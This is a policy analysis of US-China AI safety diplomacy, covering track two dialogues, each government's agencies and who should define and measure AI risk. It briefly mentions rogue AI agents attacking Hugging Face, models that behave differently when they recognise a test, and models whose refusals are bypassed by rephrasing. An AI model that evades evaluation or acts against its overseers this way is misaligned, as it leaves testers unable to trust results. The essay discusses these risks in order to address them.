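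Scientists are more prominent in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together people from China and several Western countries. The organisers include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024, each ended with a joint declaration. The signatories warned that terrorists could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and that people could lose control of AI, which might lead to human extinction. Some Chinese company representatives attended the second meeting, in Beijing, and IAPS, the think tank that published Guest and Williams' work, noted that the meeting's statement had corporate signatories. The group issued further statements after meeting in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

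Much less is public about the exchanges that Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convene, and it is hard to say what those exchanges have contributed. Carnegie's researchers also publish their arguments, as in Singer's article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

### How an idea can reach a government

Ideas from unofficial meetings usually start as remarks that somebody then has to write down. Chan, for example, expanded Kahl's comments in writing, and members of both delegations replied. Drafting brings out disagreements that a friendly conversation can hide. It also gives officials something to read, which matters because few of them will have been at the meeting.

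Participants then take the idea to officials in memos and briefings, often to people they used to work with. Edelman told Hass in the Brookings podcast that officials "rely on deep expertise" from outsiders who can suggest policy directions. But participants may not know the right people. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes track two researchers and the specialists who brief congressional committees on AI strategy as working in "largely separate professional worlds". The members of Congress whose support a proposal would eventually need might not know about it, even if a few China experts at the State Department do.

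Participants can also carry an idea into government by taking a job there. Someone who has spent five years discussing nuclear command with Chinese experts already has a good sense of what they are likely to accept. But most of the Americans named here moved in the opposite direction. Edelman, Hass and Kahl had served in government before they spoke publicly for this dialogue, and Beran went from the National Security Council to the National Committee. Former officials know how a ministry works and what kind of paper it can use, but they still have to persuade their successors.

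Before a government adopts an idea from a track two dialogue, an official has to put it into a draft, other departments have to accept it, and the other country has to agree to the wording. This may not happen until an event makes the subject urgent. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote that the limited release of Claude Mythos had apparently changed the Trump administration's attitude to reviewing new models. A paper on testing that had attracted little interest in 2025 could therefore be useful in May 2026.

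It is difficult to tell where the ideas in official statements came from because the statements do not cite sources. Chan proposed emergency lines in January 2026, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The October 2025 text called for official talks on testing methods, and a year later Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to cover those methods. Both cases are consistent with track two having influenced policy. But governments have used hotlines for decades, and an official worried about dangerous models might think of comparing tests without getting the idea from Brookings.

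Governments also bring ideas to track two. Beran's colleagues used unofficial meetings to test ways of resuming military talks, and Mundie sounded out Chinese contacts before the New York meeting. An unofficial text may resemble a later official one because the experts influenced the officials, or because they were discussing something the officials already wanted.

### Did track two lead to Geneva and Lima?

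MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They describe that meeting as focused on military uses of AI, which does not match the two governments' summaries. Hass is a member of the dialogue and would have a reason to claim some credit for Geneva, but called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

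Both accounts can be partly true. Five years of unofficial meetings may have helped convince the governments that AI was a suitable subject for talks, even if nobody then prepared the talks properly. But anyone who says that track two laid the groundwork for Geneva has to explain why the delegations came to discuss different things.

The evidence that track two dialogue contributed to the Lima statement is stronger. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in track two dialogue on military AI, told NPR that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the same subject. The timing and subject both fit. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for five years when the presidents met in Lima, and two months after the summit Brookings listed among the dialogue's contributions "agreements to emphasize the importance of maintaining human control over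 nuclear decisionmaking". Brookings did not say when the participants reached these agreements or whether either government used them, and the phrase might even refer to the presidents' own statement.

The Chinese account is more modest. In an essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS describes both Geneva and Lima as steps taken by the governments and gives track two no credit for either. Sun calls unofficial dialogue a "supplementary channel" that can build expert consensus and "eventually support official talks". A Chinese scholar might hesitate to claim credit for something Xi had said, so Sun's modesty is only weak evidence that the dialogue had no effect. Still, the public case for track two's influence lacks a memo, an early draft or a negotiator's recollection that connects what the experts agreed to what the presidents announced.

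Anyone arguing that the Lima statement depended on track two would also have to show what the governments would have done without those dialogues. If both already held the position and were willing to state it together, the experts' work was helpful at most. The United States had said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The State of AI Safety in China* records similar, though more general, remarks by Chinese officials. Wu Zhaohui, then vice-minister of science and technology, stressed human control of AI at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, did the same the following spring.

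Neither of these Chinese remarks was specifically about nuclear weapons. Beijing still had to decide to apply the general principle to its most sensitive weapons in a joint statement with Washington, and track two could have helped with that decision. Chinese experts might have reassured their government that the sentence was not a trap, or the two groups might have found wording that both militaries could accept. For Shanahan's "only possible" to be right, officials must also have been unable to do this themselves in the six months between Geneva and Lima. They had other ways to talk during that time, and the sentence they agreed on was short.

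On the public evidence, track two probably made the statement easier, and perhaps quicker, to agree on. Shanahan may know of conversations that would settle the question. The claim would be much stronger if a Chinese or American negotiator remembered taking the sentence from an unofficial paper, and much weaker if the records showed that each delegation had brought its own ministry's standard wording.

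*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, makes a similar claim about the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It says that statements from unofficial meetings, including the group's Beijing meeting, have "informed" later official negotiations. This claim is plausible but weak, since a statement can inform officials who then ignore it.

The experts may find it easier to show their influence on whatever follows Lima. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and suggests going through such a system and a possible conflict step by step to find where AI adds danger. Sun also wants to extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, and proposes that track two participants start working out which ones. If they publish a list and the governments later adopt a similar one, the experts' influence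 will be much easier to see.

### Objections to track two

The most common objection to track two dialogues is that participants cannot commit their governments, so what they agree on can be a poor guide to what those governments will do. In October 2025 the National Committee's delegates agreed that there was "some urgency" to create a framework for official talks on AI. The governments took almost 11 months to hold a session. The delegates also wanted a dialogue on loss of control, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese regulators are still mainly concerned with political content and information security. Proposals about loss of control are therefore "unlikely to gain traction" with them, although proposals to cooperate against criminals and terrorists might.

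Edelman replies that track two can never have more access than official talks and has to justify itself with better ideas. Kennedy told NPR that the meetings also provide "a sort of road map" of how each side might react in different situations. Participants can occasionally do practical work, as American scientists did in 1986 when they helped to set up seismic monitoring near a Soviet nuclear test site. These replies are enough to defend track two as research and preparation, but not as a substitute for official talks when a government refuses to hold them.

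Some critics doubt that Chinese experts can speak freely, and an American participant cannot know what a Chinese colleague has decided not to say. But Shanahan has heard Chinese participants admit that China is "not at parity" with the United States in some areas of AI. Even in public, Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not set out a clear agenda for the new official dialogue and had let the United States shape much of the discussion. A spokesperson would not make even this mild criticism. A Chinese expert who only repeats the official position can still be useful to Americans who want to know how firmly Beijing holds it.

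Participants also tend to select one another. Xiao, for example, belongs to both the Brookings dialogue and the National Committee's. People who think that talking to the other country is pointless rarely spend four days doing it, so agreement among those who attend is weak evidence that sceptics at home could accept the result. O'Hanlon's doubts about Chan's proposals show that members disagree, but more about how to cooperate than about whether to try. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to best practice for organisers, because the quality of such events depends heavily on how they are run. Organisers could invite more critics and more engineers, and the National Committee's delegates asked for AI companies to take part. A more varied group would probably reach fewer but more valuable agreements.

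Other people stay away because attending could harm them. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and some worry that a technical discussion could make later travel harder or damage their employer. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries. The National Committee's delegates asked the United States to make it easier for Chinese chip and AI scholars to get visas for conferences. These measures would help with travel but do less to protect reputations. An engineer at an American AI company may still have to justify a video call with a Chinese laboratory to a security officer or a congressional committee, and the people with the most recent knowledge of frontier models probably have the most to lose.

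A government could encourage unofficial meetings to look cooperative while changing nothing. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argued that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. McGuire was writing about official talks, but the suspicion applies even more to track two, which requires almost nothing of a government. Chinese participants can be just as suspicious of Washington, which talks about shared risks while adding sanctions.

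Defenders of track two dialogue can argue that it does not require either side to trust the other. According to China-US Focus, discussions of military AI are likely to be most productive in track two, as long as participants concentrate on practice rather than principles. In past exchanges, experts have worked through case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI. An American participant in such a simulation can learn how Chinese experts might interpret a malfunctioning drone, whatever Beijing's reasons for letting them attend. Attendance is poor evidence of a government's intentions. A better sign would be a greater commitment, such as sending its own testing specialists to the next round of official talks.

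## Who has the knowledge and who has the authority in each country

Neither government can easily send testing specialists to official talks, because few of them work for the officials who run the talks. Researchers at AI companies and a few institutes know how to test a frontier model, but the presidents and ministers who decide policy do not. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which maps both systems as they stood in mid-2026, calls this the expertise-authority gap. It treats the gap as a practical obstacle to agreement, in addition to the two governments' distrust of each other.

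Xiao uses the same phrase in a slightly different sense, for a gap between government and the companies, universities and safety groups that hold much of the latest knowledge. Asia Society mostly means a gap inside government, between the agencies that test models and the agencies with power. The difference affects who should attend the talks, because ministers could close the gap inside government by bringing their own government's testers, but would also need people from outside government to close the one Xiao describes.

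### Five functions in two systems

Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier models into five functions. No agency in either country performs all of them.

| Function | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear security agency; the NSA for cyber abilities | Research institutes, with no central government tester |
| National security review | NSA and other intelligence agencies; National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
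| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | State planning commission; industry and science ministries |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue; State Department | Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the Commerce Ministry; Foreign Ministry |
| Final political decision | The president | Xi Jinping and the top party leadership |

The table leaves out China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, because its work on online content, data security and algorithms does not fit neatly into any one row. No American agency has an equivalent job.

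### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the US government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. CAISI can make recommendations, but it does not license models and cannot delay a release.

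CAISI has also had a turbulent year. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and CAISI seems to have had no permanent head since. A Chinese official who wanted a working relationship with the head of CAISI would have had to start again twice in four months. Burns's removal also points to a deeper problem, because the government needs people who have worked inside the leading companies. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports.

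The Energy Department has a smaller group of testers. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories to test, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. According to Asia Society, no other part of the government had regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models by mid-2026. The agency and Anthropic also developed software to detect nuclear misuse, and they are sharing the method with other companies. Asia Society thinks these testers would be hard to leave out if the talks turned to weapons of mass destruction.

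The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, so it knows a great deal about carrying out cyberattacks and defending against them. Its director also commands the military's cyber forces. Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role in assessing AI models, but doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of talks with China.

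The National Cyber Director works in the White House and coordinates the defence of networks across government. Sean Cairncross held the post in mid-2026. His office helped draft the executive order of June 2026, which encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. A classified test is meant to identify those models. The order gives the security agencies a way to look at a model early, but a company can decline.

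The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, has mainly promoted AI and has done little on the risks of frontier models. Kratsios does have a Chinese counterpart, the science minister Yin Hejun. The two met at a G20 event in the United States in early September 2026, and Kratsios called the meeting "great", according to Chen.

No US agency has the job of deciding whether a company may release a model, but the Commerce Department came close to doing so in June. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government restricted foreign access to the model under export control law, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether. The government had lifted the controls by mid-July. An office with the right legal power can therefore stop a release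 in practice, even though Congress granted that power for a different purpose.

Treasury leads the dialogue with China because the dialogue grew out of trade talks that Bessent already ran. Bessent has Trump's backing, but his staff is small and Treasury has little experience with AI. After the New York meeting, Bessent compared AI to "any cross-border activity" that would benefit from more transparency, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). That is a natural comparison for a finance minister, but by November Bessent was promising an exchange on how to test models before release, which is CAISI's work.

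The State Department has a bureau for arms control, deterrence and stability, whose duties include new technologies and the risk of escalation. It would be an obvious choice to handle talks on AI in weapons, but a less obvious one for talks on commercial models, because companies have so much money at stake in how governments test and release them.

The president can overrule all these offices. The Straits Times reported that Trump agreed to the alert channel in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails in case the United States lost its lead. On 4 October, he announced a White House task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, were to head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold,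 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

It is not yet clear how much the task force changes who has authority in the United States. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes its mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". If it succeeds, Bessent could go to China with a position that the rest of the government accepts. So far, though, it has added authority at the top but not much expertise, since neither of the two offices that head it specialises in testing models. It is also unclear from the public record whether the task force will direct the China talks or run alongside them.

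### China

Unlike CAISI, the Cyberspace Administration of China can refuse the models it examines. Generative AI services need clearance through its registration system, and developers of large foundation models must go through a security assessment. On paper, then, the gap between knowledge and authority is narrower in China.

China's internet regulator, which examines AI models, developed around the control of online information. In mid-2026 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The regulator can require a company to fix a chatbot's political answers, but it is less clear whether it can measure how much the same chatbot would help somebody make a pathogen. It knows about such dangers, because a standards committee working under its guidance has listed them in an official framework. But Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no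 agency with a clear mandate to test for them.

The other ministries are each responsible for part of the subject. The industry ministry sets technical standards. The science ministry funds research, and one of its vice-ministers has sometimes represented China at international AI safety meetings. The state planning commission directs investment in data centres and has gained influence over AI policy, but frontier model safety is not its main concern. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence, while the Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime and enforces network security rules.

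China's military has its own channel to the country's leaders. Since 2018, its teams in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an have looked for commercial inventions with military uses and passed their assessments upwards. These teams could learn about a company's new AI model long before diplomats do.

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China in many international AI meetings, but it lacks both the rank and the technical staff to direct the rest of the government. It relies on outside advisers, including a Tsinghua University institute led by Xue Lan, who also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. An American negotiator could reach a clear understanding with the Foreign Ministry without the planning commission, the regulator or the military knowing about it.

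Above the ministries, responsibility for AI is divided among several leaders:

- He Lifeng, a vice-premier, oversees finance and trade negotiations with the United States, and has allies in the planning commission.
- Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Ding belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven-member top body, and He Lifeng does not.
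- Cai Qi, another member of that committee and Xi's chief of staff, sat on the party commission above the internet regulator in mid-2026.

Before the New York talks, one of Chen's sources said Beijing might choose Ding instead of He Lifeng to lead them, and Kratsios and Yin might attend. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour about Cai. In the end Beijing sent He Lifeng, and Xinhua's account does not mention Yin or Kratsios. Beijing assigned AI to its trade negotiator, much as Washington had assigned it to Bessent. The two leads are well matched in rank and portfolio, but neither runs AI policy at home.

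Reuters reported Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. The Pentagon and the Chinese military would have to carry it out, but a Treasury secretary announced it, and the Chinese official he usually deals with handles trade and finance.

Xi could order all these bodies to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in October that an official dialogue matters because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The joint announcement in September seems to have given them approval to talk. Sharing test results or changing how a ministry works would require separate approval.

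### CAISI and CnAISDA

Americans most often name the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as CAISI's Chinese counterpart. Its founders presented it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CAISI is a government agency whose staff test models, while CnAISDA is a network of existing institutes. It does no testing of its own, although several of its members do.

Those members include the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, research institutes at Tsinghua and in Shanghai, and two bodies that work on industrial policy and standards. Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao are among the group's senior backers. The Shanghai AI Lab probably has the strongest claim to be a technical counterpart. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

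If CAISI and CnAISDA agreed on a method for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack, CAISI could apply it to the next American model a company submitted. CnAISDA could recommend the method to its members, but it would have no testers of its own and no evident power to make anyone else use it. Secrecy is also a problem, because CAISI can work with the intelligence agencies on classified tests, whereas Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese institutes have similar arrangements with their security ministries.

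The Beijing Academy is a likely candidate, but in March 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. CAISI presents a political problem because it has published assessments of Chinese models that Beijing may regard as unfair. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings.

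The mismatch makes one popular proposal harder to carry out. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular contact between "specialized technical experts working in key government agencies in both countries". The United States has such experts, but most of China's seem to work in institutes. Beijing could solve this by naming one or two institutes as its official testers for the dialogue, and Asia Society hopes the talks will encourage it to do so. Asia Society is also watching for whether Beijing includes Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a sign of how technical a team it intends to send.

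It would be a mistake to wait for China to build a copy of CAISI. The American agency depends on companies' goodwill and has no power over releases, so it is not a finished example to follow. To compare test methods, the two sides mainly need people who run tests and are allowed to talk about them.

### What companies know and what they want

Frontier models, unlike the first nuclear weapons, were built by private companies rather than governments. The companies' engineers choose what goes into a model, watch its abilities develop during training, and test versions that outsiders never see. A government tester normally sees only what the company hands over, for as long as the company allows. Even a perfectly run CAISI would therefore know less about a new model than its developers.

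Rogue agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Chen attributes the account of what they did to OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers, who published it in late August. Xiao adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the incident. If US and Chinese officials had met soon after the attack to discuss what went wrong, engineers from these companies would have been the most useful people to bring.

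Companies also make decisions that look like government policy. In April Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences, and by July 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, none of them in China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The expertise-authority gap is therefore incomplete, because some experts also had considerable authority over who could use the model.

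In talks, company experts could explain how they run red teams, which safeguards failed and how long repairs take. Singer also wants Washington to work closely with the developers to avoid giving away company or national secrets by accident. An official may not realise that an innocent-sounding detail about a test would help somebody get round it, but the person who designed the test would.

Singer also warns officials to consider the companies' own interests. Experts can be biased without being dishonest. An expert who has spent two years building a test will tend to think it measures the right thing, and their company's own models may happen to pass it. Someone whose company sells access to closed models has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open-weight models, while a Chinese engineer has a commercial reason to play them down, since most Chinese developers release their models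 that way. Either company might welcome a threshold that its own latest model falls just below and its rival's next model would exceed.

The kind of company also matters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was present at the Trump–Xi summits in Beijing and Washington. Nvidia makes the chips at the centre of the export control dispute, so it has a very large stake in the relationship, but it is not the most obvious source of expertise on whether a language model can be tricked into helping a terrorist. A company's staff also do not all share its aims. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly called for "pacing the frontier", a slower and more managed development of advanced AI.

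Governments can reduce the bias by hearing from several companies with different business models and having a government tester check their claims. Outside auditors may also become a source of expertise. The White House task force met on 3 December with the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies now have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, although Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date. The auditors should be more detached than employees, but the companies will be paying them.

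Beijing already suspects that the leading American companies are becoming part of the US national security system, and including their staff in a government delegation would seem to confirm this. Rather than excluding them for this reason, it would be better to give them a limited and clearly stated role.

### The case for mixed delegations

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send technical experts with their senior officials, partly because, they argue, officials cannot judge a technical proposal alone. At the Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two sides discuss models that behave differently when they recognise a test. If He Lifeng proposed a joint method for catching such models, Bessent could not tell whether it worked, or whether using it would reveal something about American models.

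Bessent could take the proposal home and ask CAISI about it. That would work for a written text that stayed the same for a month, but it works badly in a conversation where each answer changes the proposal. Officials therefore always need experts to consult, though they need them in the room mainly when the two sides are working something out together.

Experts cannot settle anything without officials. If a CAISI scientist and a researcher from Shanghai agreed on the right way to test a model, their agreement would not bind either government. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of methods rather than a negotiation in which the two sides trade concessions. Even that needs officials, because somebody has to authorise a government scientist to describe an unpublished method to a foreign government.

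Ministers and testers do not strictly have to be in the same room. The two governments could hold separate meetings for each group and pass papers between them. But each transfer loses something, and ministers who have not heard the discussion may not see why a small change of wording matters. The stronger argument for having both present is that the delegations have to match, because American testers would have nobody to talk to if the Chinese brought diplomats.

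The 2024 Geneva meeting is weak evidence for delegations that mix officials and technical experts, though people often cite it as proof. Accounts of the American team differ, but by every account there was no real conversation between experts. However, adding a few Chinese engineers would not have changed Beijing's wish to talk about export controls.

It supports at least as well the view that diplomats should settle the agenda before experts join. Xiao considers the main obstacles political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings. The official talks need a minimum of confidence, and Xiao thinks new sanctions just before a session would damage it. On this view, if testers join too early, complaints about chips will take up their two days of meetings.

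This order has a lot in its favour, but diplomats can agree on an agenda without agreeing on what it means. "Safety evaluation" might mean cyber defence to the Americans and access to American models to the Chinese. Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it, and people in Washington easily hear this as a demand for technology. A technical adviser could spot the misunderstanding quickly, so the preparatory stage needs one or two such advisers on each side. The larger group can wait until there is a definite subject. "Risks and benefits", the phrase in the September texts, was too vague for a tester to prepare for, but the methods for testing models before release, which Bessent mentioned in November, are specific enough.

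A more serious worry is that a bigger delegation will give away information. Technical experts would notice more than diplomats, but they also know more that they could reveal. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended the talks in July partly because they help Washington learn what China is doing and where it is vulnerable, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Chinese officials can presumably see the same advantage for themselves.

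The security risk depends more on what participants know than on how many attend. A scientist who has tested models in a top-secret laboratory is a greater risk than five generalists, and might have to be left out. For the others, the governments can agree in advance on limits to what they discuss. Singer would rule out any discussion of how testers get models to disclose sensitive data, and of specialist biological knowledge that makes a model more dangerous. Participants could still discuss many other topics, including how to organise a red team.

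Mixed delegations may also be slower, because every agency with a seat can object and the divisions in Trump's cabinet would carry over into the delegation. Two people with instructions will produce a one-page summit statement faster, but the agencies left out can still obstruct it afterwards. Asia Society argues that approval by leaders, without agencies able to follow it up, "produces a channel rather than a process". The planned alert channel is at some risk of this. In mid-November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

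### What each person can do in the room

A workable delegation could be quite small, with one or two people in each of four roles.

| Role | Can do | Cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political lead, such as Bessent or He Lifeng | Accept or refuse a proposal within the leader's instructions; press other departments to follow up | Judge whether a test works; commit the military or the regulators without backing from the top |
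| Diplomat | Settle the wording and the order of business; keep in touch between meetings | Decide whether a threshold makes technical sense; authorise the release of test results |
| Government tester, or an institute that Beijing names for the purpose | Explain and compare methods; say what a result would and would not prove | Promise that a company will submit a model; reveal classified results without permission |
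| Company expert | Explain how a model behaves, what went wrong in an incident and what a repair would involve | Speak for the government or for rival companies; act as the only judge of the employer's own model |

Suppose the Chinese side offers to exchange methods for testing whether a model gives dangerous help with biology. An American tester asks how the Chinese institute scores its results and learns that it counts a refusal as a pass, even if the model answers when someone rephrases the question. A company expert warns privately that the full list of test questions would be useful to a terrorist, so the tester suggests exchanging the scoring rules and keeping the questions secret. The diplomats write this down in both languages, in wording that can't be read as a promise of access to models. Bessent and He Lifeng can then approve the exchange, which they lacked the technical knowledge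 to design themselves.

Company experts do not need to be present when the political leads decide. A delegation could invite them to the technical session and ask them to leave before any bargaining over chips or tariffs, where their employers have the most to gain.

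## Who should define AI risk

In the biology example, American and Chinese testers could exchange their scoring rules and still disagree about how much help with a pathogen is too much. People tend to call both subjects "defining the risk", although the phrase covers four separate acts:

- listing the kinds of harm that matter
- choosing a measurement for each kind
- setting a threshold, which is the measured level at which a model or an event triggers an agreed response, such as a review before release
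- deciding how much risk to accept

Technical experts from both countries should choose the measurements, since technical knowledge helps a great deal with that choice. It helps very little in deciding how much danger people should live with, so political leaders should make that decision. Both groups should help set the list and the threshold, since each mixes facts about models with judgements about what matters.

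### What the existing definitions cover

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review chaired by Bengio. Xiao has proposed that the official dialogue start from the report's three groups of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as the effects of AI on jobs and education. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks cited the report in May 2026 when arguing that AI risk had become a global problem.

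Even a list this short involves political choices. Xiao's first group covers criminals and terrorists but not governments, so neither side has to discuss its own hackers, which makes the list easier to sign. The priorities are also open to dispute. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) pictures AI risk as a pyramid, with dangers such as AI-assisted pathogens at the tip, privacy and liability in the middle, and the effects on work and social life at the base. US-China talks concentrate on the tip, but the contributor thinks the base may matter most in the long run. Engineers have no more authority than anyone else to decide whether job losses belong on the same list as pathogens.

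China's official list is longer. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the internet regulator and with contributions from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly 30 risks in the framework, including terrorists learning how to make weapons of mass destruction and people losing control of AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the drafters sorted the risks into three classes: those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society and the environment.

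The framework also has five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". Regulators are meant to grade a risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general, and the regulators for each sector still have to work out what belongs in each grade. The framework is not binding, but Chinese officials tend to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading. It is less clear how Beijing would rank the 30 risks, though Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain its main concern.

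The American definition is much narrower. The classified test in Trump's executive order of June 2026 measures only a model's cyber abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA consults other officials and then sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order rules out any mandatory licence. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the resulting arrangements exempted Chinese open-weight models and were still secret in September, when lawsuits were seeking their release. The Center regards the arrangements as licensing in practice.

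| Act | International AI Safety Report, as Xiao summarises it | China's Framework 2.0 | US order of June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing harms | Misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, systemic risks | Nearly 30 risks in three classes | Advanced cyber abilities only |
| Choosing a measurement | Reviews the evidence but prescribes no test | Three broad factors: intelligence, use and scale | A classified benchmark |
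| Setting a threshold | None | Five grades, which regulators must adapt | A level that the NSA director determines |
| Accepting risk | Left to governments | Left largely to regulators | Left largely to companies, which may decline to take part |

To adopt China's grades, American officials would have to invent the tests behind them, and Chinese officials would have to find out what the American threshold is before they could adopt it.

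### Forty-four documents compared

Official lists of AI risks can look more alike than the tests behind them. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They included regulations, technical standards, party documents, company white papers and reports companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and marked passages about a risk or a way of governing it, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University catalogue of AI rules.

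This produced 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap between the two countries' positions on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

The overlap was strong for unreliable systems and for users not knowing how a system works or what it is. It was moderate for bias, weak cybersecurity, decisions that nobody can explain, systems that fail in unusual conditions, and dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. It was weak only for privacy. The two countries agreed less on what to do about the risks. They agreed strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting many groups, moderately on evaluations, red teaming and outside audits, and weakly on legal liability and information disclosure.

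Two governments can list the same dangerous capability as a harm but measure it differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a person could already do with the internet. A tester using the Chinese method counts forbidden answers, whereas one using the American method would compare people working with and without the model. A model that recites a page from a chemistry textbook could fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. A model that avoids every forbidden answer but helps someone fix a failed experiment could get the opposite results.

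The two countries also set different thresholds. Biden's order required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained on biological sequences. In China, a company had to register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The size of a training run and the reach of a service are easier to establish than danger, but neither measures danger directly.

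The comparison reflects the situation in early 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often their coders agreed, so the line between "strong" and "moderate" depends on their judgement. In 2024 they found that American documents paid more attention to weapons and loss of control than Chinese ones. China's Framework 2.0 now covers both subjects in some detail, while the American order of June 2026 provides a test only for cyber abilities, so China's official list has become the broader one, at least on paper.

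### Words that hide disagreement

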